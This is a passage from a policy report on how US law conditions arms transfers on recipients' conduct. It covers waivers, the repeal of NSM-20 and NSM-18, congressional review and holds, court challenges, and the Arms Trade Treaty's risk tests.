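How well the threat of a cut-off deters abuse depends on how often governments that continue the abuse get waivers. If a president grants waivers to nine governments in ten, but only because those nine have stopped recruiting children, the tenth can expect to lose its aid, and the threat works well despite a 90% waiver rate. The 97% figure for the child soldiers law therefore does not settle how well the law deters recruitment, especially as it measures money rather than the chance of a waiver. But Somalia kept its waivers while its forces kept recruiting children, which a recipient would notice.

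The model is incomplete. Governments do not assign a monetary value to every military gain, and some may fear being publicly listed even if they would lose no money. The model also assumes that the availability of a waiver does not affect the chance of a finding, but officials have more reason to avoid making a finding if it will stop every shipment. If removing the waiver cut the chance of a finding from 50% to 5%, the expected loss would be $20 million, the same as with the 90% waiver rate.

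### Why lawmakers include waivers

Congress might not pass some of these conditions without a waiver. Lawmakers cannot foresee every war or hostage crisis, and many would hesitate to vote for a ban that could cut off a partner during one. Fletcher and Stohl, who criticise how presidents have used the child soldiers waiver, accept that Congress included it to protect national security and that such clauses are common in foreign affairs laws. The 1998 nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan had no usable waiver, and Congress began passing exemptions within weeks.

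A waiver can also make officials more willing to admit an abuse. The State Department left Iraq off the child soldiers list for years despite verified evidence, according to Fletcher and Stohl, then listed it in 2016, when Obama waived the ban to protect relations and counterterrorism work. Iraq kept its aid, and the United States put the finding on record. But a waiver was also available in 2019, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo overruled State Department officials who wanted to list Saudi Arabia over reports of children fighting for it in Yemen. Officials may still avoid listing a valued partner because the listing itself can be a penalty.

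Partial waivers let the president bargain. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would withhold some military aid from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and within five days the country signed a UN action plan to stop using child soldiers. Fletcher and Stohl report that recruitment there has since fallen significantly. Such a plan can't be negotiated from scratch in five days, so the announcement more likely sped up the signing than changed the government's mind. Still, the penalty was substantial for that country. According to Stimson's five-year review, it lost about $10 million and kept $13.5 million.

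The case of Rwanda is weaker. In 2013 the administration withheld all the aid the law covered because Rwanda supported the M23, a rebel group in Congo that recruited children by force. The M23 surrendered within weeks, but it had just lost to a UN-backed Congolese offensive. Stimson's review puts the amount withheld from Rwanda over two years at $1,464, so any influence the decision had came from the public rebuke.

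Fletcher and Stohl also warn that a government under a partial waiver may accept the loss of some arms and continue its conduct. In the invented example, withholding a third of the arms costs the government only $7 million more than it gains from the shelling, so a slightly larger military gain would make the shelling worthwhile. A president who uses partial waivers to bargain has to be willing to withhold more the next year if the conduct doesn't change.

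They recommend waivers only where a clearly identified and compelling security interest requires one and the government is making good-faith efforts to demobilise children. The president would still judge which interests are compelling. Congress could set a time limit instead. The child soldiers law already puts a five-year limit on one of its exceptions, for non-lethal supplies and some professional training. It also has a separate process for restoring aid, which requires an action plan and measures to prevent future recruitment, but a government that gets a waiver every year has little need to use it. Somalia received waivers for ten years in a row. With a five-year limit, it would have had to meet those requirements or lose the aid halfway through that period.

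## What happens when an executive memorandum does the work of a statute?

A president can put conditions on arms transfers through an administrative instrument, meaning a memorandum, executive order, policy or regulation that the executive can issue and revoke without a new law. In February 2024 President Biden used National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20) to adopt much of an amendment that a group of senators had proposed. President Trump's administration revoked the memorandum a year later.

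### From amendment to memorandum

On 7 December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, Senator Chris Van Hollen and his colleagues announced a proposed amendment to an emergency spending bill that included military aid for Israel (Vote Smart, *Durbin, Van Hollen, Kaine, Schatz, Colleagues Announce Amendment*, 2023). The draft text, *Safeguards and Accountability with Respect to Transferred Defense Articles and Defense Services*, provided that recipients "shall" use weapons supplied under the bill in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It would also have required the president to obtain assurances that recipients would cooperate with American humanitarian work, and to report to Congress on how they used the weapons.

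Nineteen senators backed the amendment, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Van Hollen, Durbin, Kaine, Schatz & Colleagues File Amendment*. Crisis Group's *Not Reassuring* (2024) argues that it mostly restated existing law and still had little chance of a majority, because Democrats were divided over Israel. The White House began negotiating with Van Hollen in December, and Biden issued NSM-20, which had the same title as the amendment, on 8 February 2024.

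The switch from amendment to memorandum widened the rule's reach from countries that received military aid under that one bill to recipients of American military aid generally, as Capital News Service's *Van Hollen, Democrats plan push for stronger policy protecting civilians* (2024) points out.

### What the memorandum required

Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Safeguards and Accountability* (2024), the Secretary of State had to obtain two written assurances before a government could receive weapons paid for by Congress:

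- that it would use them in accordance with international humanitarian law and other applicable international law
- that, wherever it used them in an armed conflict, it would help American-supported humanitarian aid get through and would not "arbitrarily deny, restrict, or otherwise impede" it

The memorandum did not cover weapons that a government bought with its own money, and the executive reads the Leahy laws the same way. The memorandum also excluded air defence systems, non-lethal equipment and weapons intended for strictly defensive use.

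The memorandum's aid assurance covered more than section 620I, which bans assistance to governments that restrict American humanitarian aid. The assurance also protected international relief efforts that the United States supported. But it allowed restrictions that were not arbitrary, and section 620I has no such qualification. A government that delayed a convoy for a genuine security inspection could keep its promise under the memorandum and still face an argument that it had triggered the statute.

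Governments already fighting with covered weapons had 45 days to give the assurances, and other existing recipients had 180. If a government missed its deadline, American officials had to pause weapons transfers to it until it signed. Section 620I has no such default. But a government could avoid the pause by signing a promise, as Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine all did within the 45 days.

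Once a government had signed its assurances, transfers continued unless the Secretary of State or the Secretary of Defense concluded that those assurances were in doubt. That secretary then had 45 days to report to the president and propose a remedy. The remedy could be anything from suspending transfers to "refreshing the assurances", so a government that broke its promise might only have to repeat it. Either secretary could also waive the requirements in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", but had to tell Congress within seven days of notifying the president.

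The two departments had to send Congress an unclassified written report within 90 days and then once every fiscal year. They had to assess credible allegations of unlawful use and say whether each recipient had kept its aid assurance and complied with section 620I. However, officials had to determine whether a recipient had broken international law only if they "reasonably" could, and the memorandum gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

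### How much of it was new?

The White House said that NSM-20 created no new standards. State Department officials repeated this at a congressional briefing on 22 March 2024, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *NSM 20 Letter to President Biden and Secretary Blinken* (2024). The letter came from two senior Republicans, Michael McCaul and Jim Risch, who wanted Biden to repeal the memorandum. They argued that it set no objective test for "credible and reliable" assurances and was meant to placate anti-Israel sentiment.

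The Times of Israel's *Trump rips up Biden memo aimed at Israel on rights abuses* identifies the written commitment and the report to Congress as new, but the commitment had precedents. Crisis Group says the Trump administration sought assurances from Saudi Arabia in 2017 before it resumed sales of guided bombs for the war in Yemen. The Saudi-led coalition later hit a school bus full of children with an American guided bomb, and the sales continued.

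The report was the more substantial addition because it required officials to state in writing whether a country complied with section 620I, and the statute requires no such statement.

### The May 2024 report

The State Department delivered the first report on 10 May 2024, two days late. Its officials had three months to cover seven countries at war, with no additional resources. They judged all seven governments' assurances credible and reliable enough for transfers to continue.

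The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) concluded that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with international humanitarian law "or with established best practices for mitigating civilian harm". An army can fall short of best practice without breaking the law, so the "or" keeps this conclusion from being a finding of illegality. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* criticises the report for avoiding specific legal determinations.

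The department explained that it could not reach firm conclusions about individual strikes because it had no staff on the ground in Gaza, Hamas operated among civilians, and Israel had not shared complete information about which weapons it had used. Officials had received 85 reports of civilian harm to review and had closed about 40% of the cases. They knew of no Israeli prosecution for harming civilians or violating the law of war since 7 October 2023, though Israel had opened criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies had no direct indication that Israel was deliberately targeting civilians, but thought it could do more to avoid harming them.

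The department reasoned that individual violations do not disprove a country's overall commitment to the law if the country investigates them properly. That principle is sensible for an army that makes occasional mistakes, but it works less well when the recipient also controls the evidence, because withholding information makes an adverse finding less likely. NSM-20 could have treated a refusal to share information as a reason to doubt the recipient's assurances, but it did not.

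The findings on humanitarian aid were more specific. Israel "did not fully cooperate" with American efforts to get aid into Gaza, particularly in the first months. Some senior Israeli officials had encouraged protests against aid convoys and attacks on them. Israel had rejected supplies inconsistently and had never issued a definitive list of what it would allow in. Yet the department did "not currently assess" that Israel was restricting American aid within the meaning of section 620I.

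The defence of that conclusion depends mostly on the word "currently". Section 620I is written in the present tense, and Israel had opened crossings after Biden pressed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu on 4 April. More supplies entered Gaza that month than in any other since the war began. But some of the obstacles remained in May, including the missing list, and the statute also covers indirect restrictions. The department also discussed whether Israel's restrictions were arbitrary, a test found in the memorandum but not in section 620I. The memorandum's weaker standard may have influenced how officials read the statute's stricter one.

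### Thirty days in autumn 2024

Aid deliveries then fell by more than half. On 13 October 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote to two Israeli ministers that Israel must act "starting now and within 30 days" (Axios, *U.S. demands Israel improve humanitarian conditions in Gaza or risk military aid*, 2024). They added that failure to show a sustained commitment "may have implications" under NSM-20 and American law.

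The US letter, reproduced in Al Majalla's *Full text of US letter to Israel*, demanded that Israel let in at least 350 trucks a day, open a fifth crossing, pause fighting for aid deliveries, waive customs requirements on the route from Jordan and let displaced people move inland before winter. It did not specify what would happen if Israel refused. In the same week, about 100 American military personnel were arriving in Israel to operate a missile defence battery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel and U.S. Aid* (2024).

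On 4 November the State Department's spokesman gave Israel a "fail" grade on its progress (Lee, 2024, *US gives Israel a 'fail' grade on improving aid to Gaza*). The deadline arrived eight days later. At the *Department Press Briefing* (2024), another spokesman, Vedant Patel, said Israel had reopened one crossing, opened another, waived the customs requirement and expanded a humanitarian zone. He said the department had not assessed that Israel was violating American law, and he announced no change in policy. When a reporter objected that the letter had demanded all the steps, not just some, Patel answered that what mattered was "the totality of the progress".

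The number of trucks remained far below the target. *Biden to Continue Arming Israel Despite Insufficient Aid to Gaza* (Klare, 2024) gives an average of 58 a day in late October. A reporter at the briefing cited Israeli figures of 624 so far in November, or roughly 52 a day. Israel's formal reply, *Israeli Commitments Regarding Gaza* (Katz and Dermer, 2024), claimed that Israel was "enabling" more than 200 a day and blamed the UN and other agencies for sending too few trucks to the crossings. These figures are hard to reconcile, unless Israel was counting the trucks it was willing to admit. Israel missed the largest demand by a wide margin, but it met several of the smaller ones, so Klare goes too far in saying that it made no visible effort to comply.

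The outcome depended on what happened when each deadline was missed. Under NSM-20, transfers would have stopped automatically if the recipient had not signed the assurance in time. The October letter set no automatic consequence, so its deadline could pass without a finding, a waiver or a suspension. If missing that deadline had paused transfers, the administration would have had to either stop the weapons or take responsibility for a waiver.

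In May 2024, after Israel began a major ground operation in Rafah, Biden paused one shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs, and later released the smaller ones. That same month, his administration called Israel's assurances credible and reliable, which suggests that he used his ordinary discretion over arms deliveries rather than the memorandum's remedies.

### The repeal of NSM-20

On 21 February 2025 Trump's national security adviser, Michael Waltz, issued an order repealing NSM-20, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Times of Israel. The repeal removed the new administration's duty to give Congress its own assessment of Israel's conduct, which would have been due within months. Van Hollen called the decision "shameful".

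Congress had no vote on the repeal, and the administration did not have to show that the memorandum had failed. The Commerce Department's AI chip rules are also administrative, so a later administration can withdraw them without a new law.

### Arms transfer policy from 2023 to 2026

The same thing happened to a broader policy. Every president since Jimmy Carter has issued a conventional arms transfer policy, which guides decisions on weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Biden's was National Security Memorandum 18 (NSM-18), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2023). It forbade any transfer if the government assessed that the recipient would "more likely than not" use the arms to commit or facilitate genocide, crimes against humanity or other serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law.

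NSM-18 covered more transfers than NSM-20, including commercial sales and weapons that governments bought with their own money. Officials applying it also had to predict future conduct, so they did not need to trace a past strike to an American bomb. But the threshold was high enough that the prohibition did not apply if officials put the chance of serious violations at 40%. They could then weigh that risk against considerations such as competition with other suppliers and the health of the American arms industry. The policy set no deadline for assessments and did not require officials to publish them.

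Trump rescinded NSM-18 in March 2025 without explanation or an immediate replacement, according to *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy* (Shetty, 2025). In April, Executive Order 14268 restored his 2018 policy, which gave more weight to economic objectives but also mentioned reducing civilian harm. In February 2026, Executive Order 14383 set economic priorities for arms transfers and did not mention human rights.

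These changes may have affected fewer decisions than their wording suggests. GAO found in 2019 that an earlier policy change had not altered the process for reviewing arms transfers. That change could still have affected decisions, since officials can follow the same steps and reach different results. But the finding makes it risky to assume that stricter or looser wording leads to a change in practice.

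### Was the memorandum better than nothing?

Supporters of NSM-20 can point to the disclosures it required. Without the reporting duty, the department might never have published its list of Israeli obstructions or its position on section 620I, and critics would have had less to challenge. The department also claimed that the memorandum changed behaviour. Yeni Şafak's *Israel likely used US weapons in ways inconsistent with international law* quotes the department calling the report a "useful inducement" for Israel to let in more aid.

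The timing gives that claim some support. Aid rose in the weeks before the report was due and fell in the months after the department cleared Israel, reaching its lowest monthly total in a year in September. But Biden's direct pressure on Netanyahu in early April, days after Israeli strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen workers, could also explain the rise. The report may have added to that pressure, but the two effects are impossible to separate.

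Critics reply that the memorandum reduced the pressure for a binding rule. Crisis Group suggested in February 2024 that the memorandum might have solved a political problem for the White House by avoiding a divisive debate on Israel's conduct. It also predicted that the State Department would readily accept hollow assurances, because the officials who judged them were unlikely to contradict the president's policy. The May report and the outcome of the November deadline largely matched that prediction.

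It is less clear that the memorandum prevented a statute. The senators had 19 supporters in a chamber of 100, so without the memorandum their amendment would probably have been voted down. A recorded defeat might have helped a later campaign but would have bound nobody. Even if the amendment had passed, it would have covered only the weapons supplied under one spending bill. The version in the Congressional Record (2024) also required reports on whether recipients had met the standards in NSM-18, which Trump rescinded a year later. A statute that relies on an executive policy for its standards can lose part of its content when a president rescinds that policy.

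The amendment's main advantage would have been durability. Trump could not have repealed it by order, and his administration would have had to send Congress the reports for as long as the law required. Officials might have filed them late, as they did with the child soldiers list, but Congress could then have accused them of breaking the law.

### What survived

The repeals left the statutes in place. They removed the extra promises, the reports and the test based on predicted conduct.

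| Duty | Source | Status after the repeals |
|---|---|---|
| Use American weapons only for authorised purposes | Arms Export Control Act | In force |
| End assistance to governments that restrict American humanitarian aid | Section 620I | In force |
| End security assistance over a consistent pattern of gross violations | Section 502B | In force |
| Bar aid to units that commit gross violations | Leahy laws | In force |
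| Obtain written assurances on humanitarian law and access for aid | NSM-20 | Ended |
| Report every year on recipients' conduct and compliance with section 620I | NSM-20 | Ended |
| Refuse transfers when serious violations are more likely than not | NSM-18 | Ended |

Israel therefore still has to use American weapons for authorised purposes, and section 620I still applies if Israel restricts American aid. But officials no longer have to tell Congress each year whether Israel is meeting these conditions.

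## Can Congress or the courts enforce a condition that the executive does not apply?

Members of Congress who think an administration is ignoring a cut-off can vote against a particular sale, demand a report on the recipient, or ask the State Department to hold the sale back. The votes have never blocked a sale, so Congress has had most of its influence through informal pressure. People harmed by the weapons can sue, but judges have mostly declined to decide these cases.

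### How Congress reviews a sale

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act gives Congress a chance to stop a large sale before the government commits to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the review has five steps:

1. The State Department informally tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about the planned sale, 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. This is a long-standing practice, not a legal duty.
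2. The committees ask questions in confidence. A senior member who is dissatisfied can place a hold on the sale, and the department usually waits.
3. The president formally notifies Congress. The government then can't sign the deal, or license it if it is a commercial sale, for 30 calendar days. The wait is 15 days for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand.
4. Any member can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, which blocks the sale if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.
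5. If the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

The executive must formally notify Congress of sales to most buyers if they are worth at least $14 million for major defence equipment or $50 million for other weapons and services. For NATO members and the five other partners, the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million.

If Congress does nothing, the sale goes ahead, and the review period keeps running during a recess. In September 2026 the administration approved a $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia, according to Common Dreams' *Markey, Merkley, and Sanders Lead Charge Against Trump's $5 Billion Saudi Weapons*. The Saudis had hoped to advance the deal before the midterm elections. A 30-day review period starting with the approval on 17 September would have ended in mid-October, over two weeks before the elections.

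A single senator can force a vote on a resolution. If the Senate committee does not act on it within ten days, any senator who supports it can move to take it out of the committee's hands, and the Act limits debate. The House has no such rule, so the majority on its committee can block a resolution by not acting on it.

Congress can also stop a sale by passing an ordinary law at any time before delivery, although cancelling a signed contract may cost the United States money and offend the buyer. The president must give 30 days' notice of a shipment if a committee's chair and its senior minority member jointly request it. A House bill would create a similar review for AI chips.

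### From a simple majority to two-thirds

When Congress created this review in 1974, it could block a sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled out this kind of veto in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case in which the House alone had overturned an official decision to let a man stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The arms procedure met only the first requirement. In 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

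The table shows the effect if every member votes.

| | Votes to pass | Votes to override a veto | Votes to sustain a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House (435 members)** | 218 | 290 | 146 |
| **Senate (100 members)** | 51 | 67 | 34 |

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so 34 senators can save a sale that the other 66 and the entire House oppose.

Within months of the change, Congress nearly blocked a sale over a president's veto. In May 1986 it voted to stop a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, with 66 in favor. Under the old rule, which gave the president no veto, the May votes would have stopped the sale. The opposition still had some effect, because Reagan dropped 200 Stinger missile launchers and their missiles from the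 package on the day of his veto.

*Chadha* does not explain the whole record, though. Even when simple majorities were enough to block an arms sale, Congress never assembled them in both chambers. Only one concurrent resolution on an arms sale ever reached a floor vote in both. It concerned surveillance aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 1981, and it passed the House 301 to 111 but lost in the Senate 48 to 52, after Reagan made written commitments about the sale.

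Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress can still use a concurrent resolution to direct the president to withdraw forces from hostilities. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* notes that administrations of both parties have called this procedure unconstitutional. In 2026 both chambers passed a resolution against the Iran war, and the Trump administration ignored it, according to The New Arab's *Five ways US foreign policy may change with a Democratic Congress*.

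### Three hundred resolutions

By 2022 members of Congress had introduced 172 concurrent resolutions against arms sales. The Congressional Research Service had counted 127 joint resolutions by April 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). The total of about 300 overstates how often Congress tried, since senators introduced around 60 of them on one day in September 1976. Only one resolution became law, in 1985, and it delayed a sale to Jordan rather than blocking it.

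In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block exports of bombs, guidance equipment and related technology to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three on 24 July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes five days later.

No resolution to block a sale to Israel has got as far as a veto, but support has grown. Senator Bernie Sanders began a campaign against five sales in September 2024, and none of his resolutions against them got more than 19 votes. In July 2025, 27 senators voted to stop a sale of assault rifles to the Israeli police, according to *The Dam Breaks*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. On 15 April 2026, two further resolutions, on bombs and bulldozers, lost by 40 to 59 and 36 to 63, according to *Sen. Markey Statement on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward Markey. The 40 votes were 11 short of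 a majority of the Senate and 27 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

A resolution of disapproval also isn't a ruling on the recipient's conduct, because senators can oppose a sale over its price, its effect on another ally or the risk that China will steal the technology. Even a successful vote would stop only that sale and leave the recipient eligible for the next.

### Emergencies that skip the window

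The president can avoid the waiting period by stating in the formal notice that "an emergency exists" which requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. He must describe the emergency and justify his decision in detail, but he doesn't need anyone's agreement. In practice the Secretary of State decides whether there is an emergency.

| Date | Recipient | What the declaration covered |
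|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan | 22 transfers, including production of guided-bomb parts in Saudi Arabia |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Israel (two declarations) | Tank and artillery rounds |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Air defence support and rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers and bombs of up to 2,000 pounds |
| March 2026 | Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait | Bombs, missiles, radars and aircraft support |
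| May 2026 | Israel, the UAE, Kuwait and Qatar | Guided rockets and air defence equipment |

The entries up to March 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and those for May come from Legis1, a political news service that summarised a later CRS update. In December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) called such declarations rare. Legis1 argues that they have since become routine and have turned the review windows into "optional delays".

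Some of the emergencies were real. Ukraine was being invaded, and the March 2026 sales came within weeks of the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran. The 2019 declaration is much harder to defend, because a production agreement is unlikely to supply weapons quickly enough for an immediate crisis. However, the Act does not define an emergency or make anyone responsible for rejecting a poor justification.

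An emergency declaration removes the waiting period but not the cut-offs, so a sale to a government that section 502B covers would still be illegal. Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act separately lets the president set aside arms and aid statutes if he finds it vital to national security, for up to $750 million of cash sales and $250 million of funds a year. No country can normally receive more than $500 million of the sales or $50 million of the funds, and these caps are too low for the largest packages. The president must first consult four congressional committees. Read literally, section 614 could allow aid to a unit barred by the State Department's Leahy law, which has no waiver of its own.

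### Demanding a report

Section 502B(c) of the Foreign Assistance Act gives Congress a way around the veto. Either chamber can pass a resolution requesting a statement on a country's human rights record, and either foreign affairs committee can make the request by itself. The Secretary of State then has 30 days to describe the government's practices, explain what the United States has done about them, and say whether extraordinary circumstances justify continuing security assistance. If the Secretary misses the deadline, deliveries of that assistance must stop until the statement arrives.

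Once Congress has the statement, it can restrict or end the assistance by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Still, a statement on Israel under this section would include some of the same information as the annual reports that Congress stopped receiving when Trump repealed NSM-20, and it would cover commercial sales.

The provision is open to challenge under *Chadha*. One could argue that a single chamber is again acting with legal force outside Congress, since its request may end in a suspension of aid. But a president signed the statute that imposes the duty, and the executive can prevent the suspension by sending the report. I find this second argument more convincing, because the official in *Chadha* could do nothing to save his decision from the House.

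The Senate has rejected each of the recent attempts:

- In January 2024 it voted by 72 to 11 to set aside Sanders's request for a statement on Israel's conduct in Gaza.
- In May 2025 it rejected a request about El Salvador, where the Trump administration had sent deportees to prison, by 45 to 50.
- On 29 September 2026 it rejected Senator Chris Van Hollen's request on the West Bank by 47 to 51, according to KSL's *Senate blocks measure demanding report on rights violations in West Bank*.

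In September, every Democrat who voted except John Fetterman supported the request, as did the Republican Rand Paul. It may have been easier to support than the 2024 request because it also asked about the killing of American citizens, not only about Israel's conduct towards Palestinians. Opponents said it politicised the alliance while Israel was in conflict with Iran, according to JNS's *US Senate blocks resolution on Judea and Samaria rights report* (2026).

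### Holds without a vote

A single senior committee member can place an informal hold on a sale without a public majority. Once the formal review window ends, a sale can go ahead unless Congress has blocked it, but a hold delays the sale until the member is satisfied or gives up, as long as the State Department respects it.

Pressure at this stage has changed several sales. In 1990 the first Bush administration was reportedly planning a Saudi arms package worth more than $20 billion. After consulting Congress, it submitted about $7 billion of the most urgent items and deferred the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2017). In 2016 members objected to using American grants to help Pakistan buy eight F-16s. A resolution against the sale failed, but the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired.

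The executive honours holds only by custom, although these cases make them look stronger than resolutions, which have never stopped a sale. A 2020 report by the State Department's inspector general says the department generally waits but "is not precluded from proceeding". In February 2025 the department formally notified Congress of more than $7 billion in bombs and missiles for Israel despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee. Three weeks later Secretary of State Marco Rubio used an emergency declaration for another package. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes the disregard of informal review as a serious blow, because holds were among the few practical tools Congress had left.

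In 2026 Meeks and Jeanne Shaheen, his Senate counterpart, both placed holds on a $2.8 billion sale to Israel of 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each. Semafor first reported Shaheen's hold in July, according to Yeni Safak's *US senator blocks $2.8 billion weapons sale to Israel*. Meeks announced his in September, saying he lacked sufficient assurances that Israel would use the bombs lawfully. Rubio could again declare an emergency once the department formally notified Congress of the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026).

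Holds are also a poor substitute for a conduct condition. A member can lift a hold in return for something unrelated to the recipient's conduct. The discussions are confidential, partly to protect relations with the buyer, so a recipient may not know what it would have to change. Holds give members of Congress the same flexibility that executive officials want for bargaining and protecting relations with buyers.

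### Why judges stay out

A person who wants an American court to enforce a cut-off must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A family in Gaza that lost relatives in an air strike has suffered a concrete injury. But Israel chose the target, and it might carry out the next strike with other weapons even if a judge stopped American deliveries.

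Under the *political question doctrine*, courts also refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. In November 2023 Palestinian organisations and individuals asked a federal court in California to stop American military support for Israel, arguing that it breached the duty to prevent genocide. The judge in *Defense for Children International–Palestine v. Biden* found it plausible that Israel's conduct amounted to genocide and urged the administration to reconsider its support. But he dismissed the case in January 2024 because it challenged foreign policy decisions, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal that July.

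Those plaintiffs relied mainly on international law. A suit based on a statutory cut-off is less vulnerable to the political question objection, because judges routinely interpret statutes. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups sued because the commerce secretary had declined to certify that Japan was undermining international whaling limits. Under the statute, certification would have cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters. The Supreme Court held that it could decide the case, then ruled for the secretary by five votes to four, because the law did not clearly require him to certify every country that exceeded its whaling quota.

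In December 2024 five Palestinians brought such a suit against the State Department under the Leahy law. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions and compel action an agency has unlawfully withheld. They argued that the department's special procedure for Israeli units had stopped it from applying the ban. The phrase "credible information" gives a judge a more specific standard to apply than a general duty to prevent genocide, and the word "shall" leaves the department less discretion once that information exists. But the department can still argue that it has not finished judging the evidence, and the plaintiffs had to show that barring particular units from aid would make them safer.

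Members of Congress have done no better as plaintiffs. In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), a group of them argued that military aid to El Salvador violated section 502B. The judge declined to rule on that claim, reasoning that their dispute was with colleagues who could change the law. Under that reasoning, a member who thinks the president is breaking a law has to seek another law, which the president can veto. Courts in some other countries have examined the legality of arms exports more closely.

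### Whose power is it?

Defenders of these conditions point out that the Constitution gives Congress control of spending and the power to regulate foreign commerce. No president has an inherent right to spend public money on another country's army, so Congress can attach terms to it. A president who ignores those terms is acting against a law that he or a predecessor signed, and his authority is weakest when he does so.

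Defenders of the executive reply that the president commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy, and that an arms sale is often part of both. They add that he may have secret intelligence or be in the middle of a negotiation, and that 535 legislators cannot bargain with a foreign government. They often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court described the president as the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations.

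United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936) gives the executive less support than its language on the president's foreign affairs power suggests. Congress had authorised the president to impose the ban at issue, which covered arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay. The executive's argument is strongest against a law that tells the president what to say to a foreign government, and weakest against one that withholds money or export permission.

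### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November 2026 elections. Meeks was expected to chair the House committee and Chris Coons the Senate one, according to The National's *Who's in and who's out of US foreign policy circles* (2026). In a letter two days later, Meeks promised resolutions to end the war with Iran and said he would prioritise "clawing back" Congress's role in foreign policy. The Straits Times' *Democratic Congress could test decades of US support for Israel* reports that Van Hollen said there "should not be an Israel exception" to American law.

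Democrats disagreed on how far to go. Nearly half of House Democrats had voted that summer to cut off aid to Israel. Meeks had voted against the cut-off but supported limits on heavy bombs. Coons had opposed the April 2026 resolutions, according to CP24's *US Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026).

A Democratic chair can bring a disapproval resolution out of the House committee, which the minority could not do. But Trump has promised to be "Mr Veto", and Democrats are unlikely to find the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The election makes more difference to requests under section 502B(c), which need a majority in only one chamber and cannot be vetoed. Coons was among the Democrats who supported the West Bank request in September, so the Senate could plausibly pass a similar one in 2027. Democrats could also put conditions into annual spending bills, which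 a president can veto only by giving up money he wants for other things.

Trump said on election day that he and Netanyahu had agreed to end annual American security assistance to Israel, although it was unclear whether Trump had the legal authority to end it. If Israel bought its weapons with its own money, the Leahy laws would not cover the purchases under the executive's reading, but section 36 review and section 502B would still apply.

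## How do other countries set such conditions?

European governments mostly set conditions on arms exports by predicting misuse. Before licensing an export, officials judge how likely the buyer is to use the goods in a serious violation of international law, and they must refuse if the risk is too high. Most US cut-offs, by contrast, take effect only after someone finds that the recipient has already done something wrong. Biden's arms transfer policy, NSM-18, also relied on prediction, but it lasted only two years. In Europe the duty to assess risk comes from a treaty and EU law, so a new minister can't revoke it by memorandum.

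Under a risk test, past conduct matters only as evidence of future conduct. If an army shelled a town last month, officials can refuse to supply it without proving which gun fired. If a ceasefire then holds, or a new government replaces the commanders, officials can license exports again even if nobody has gone to prison.

### The words that set the threshold

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 contains two tests, in Articles 6 and 7. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, sets out both in full.

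Article 6 prohibits some transfers outright. A government may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its own treaty obligations. It also may not authorise one if it has "knowledge" at the time that the arms "would be used" in genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

Article 7 covers exports that Article 6 does not forbid, and officials apply it in three steps:

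1. They assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine it, and whether the buyer could use them in a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, or in terrorism or organised crime.
2. They consider measures that might reduce the risk, such as a programme agreed with the buyer.
3. They refuse the export if an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains.

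Lawyers disagree about both thresholds. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation that sued the British government, argued that "knowledge" includes what a government ought to have known, while the government said it means actual knowledge. Al-Haq also argued that a risk is "overriding" if misuse is more likely than not, but the government said the risk must outweigh the export's benefits for peace and security. On the government's reading, a large enough benefit can justify an export that will probably contribute to a war crime.

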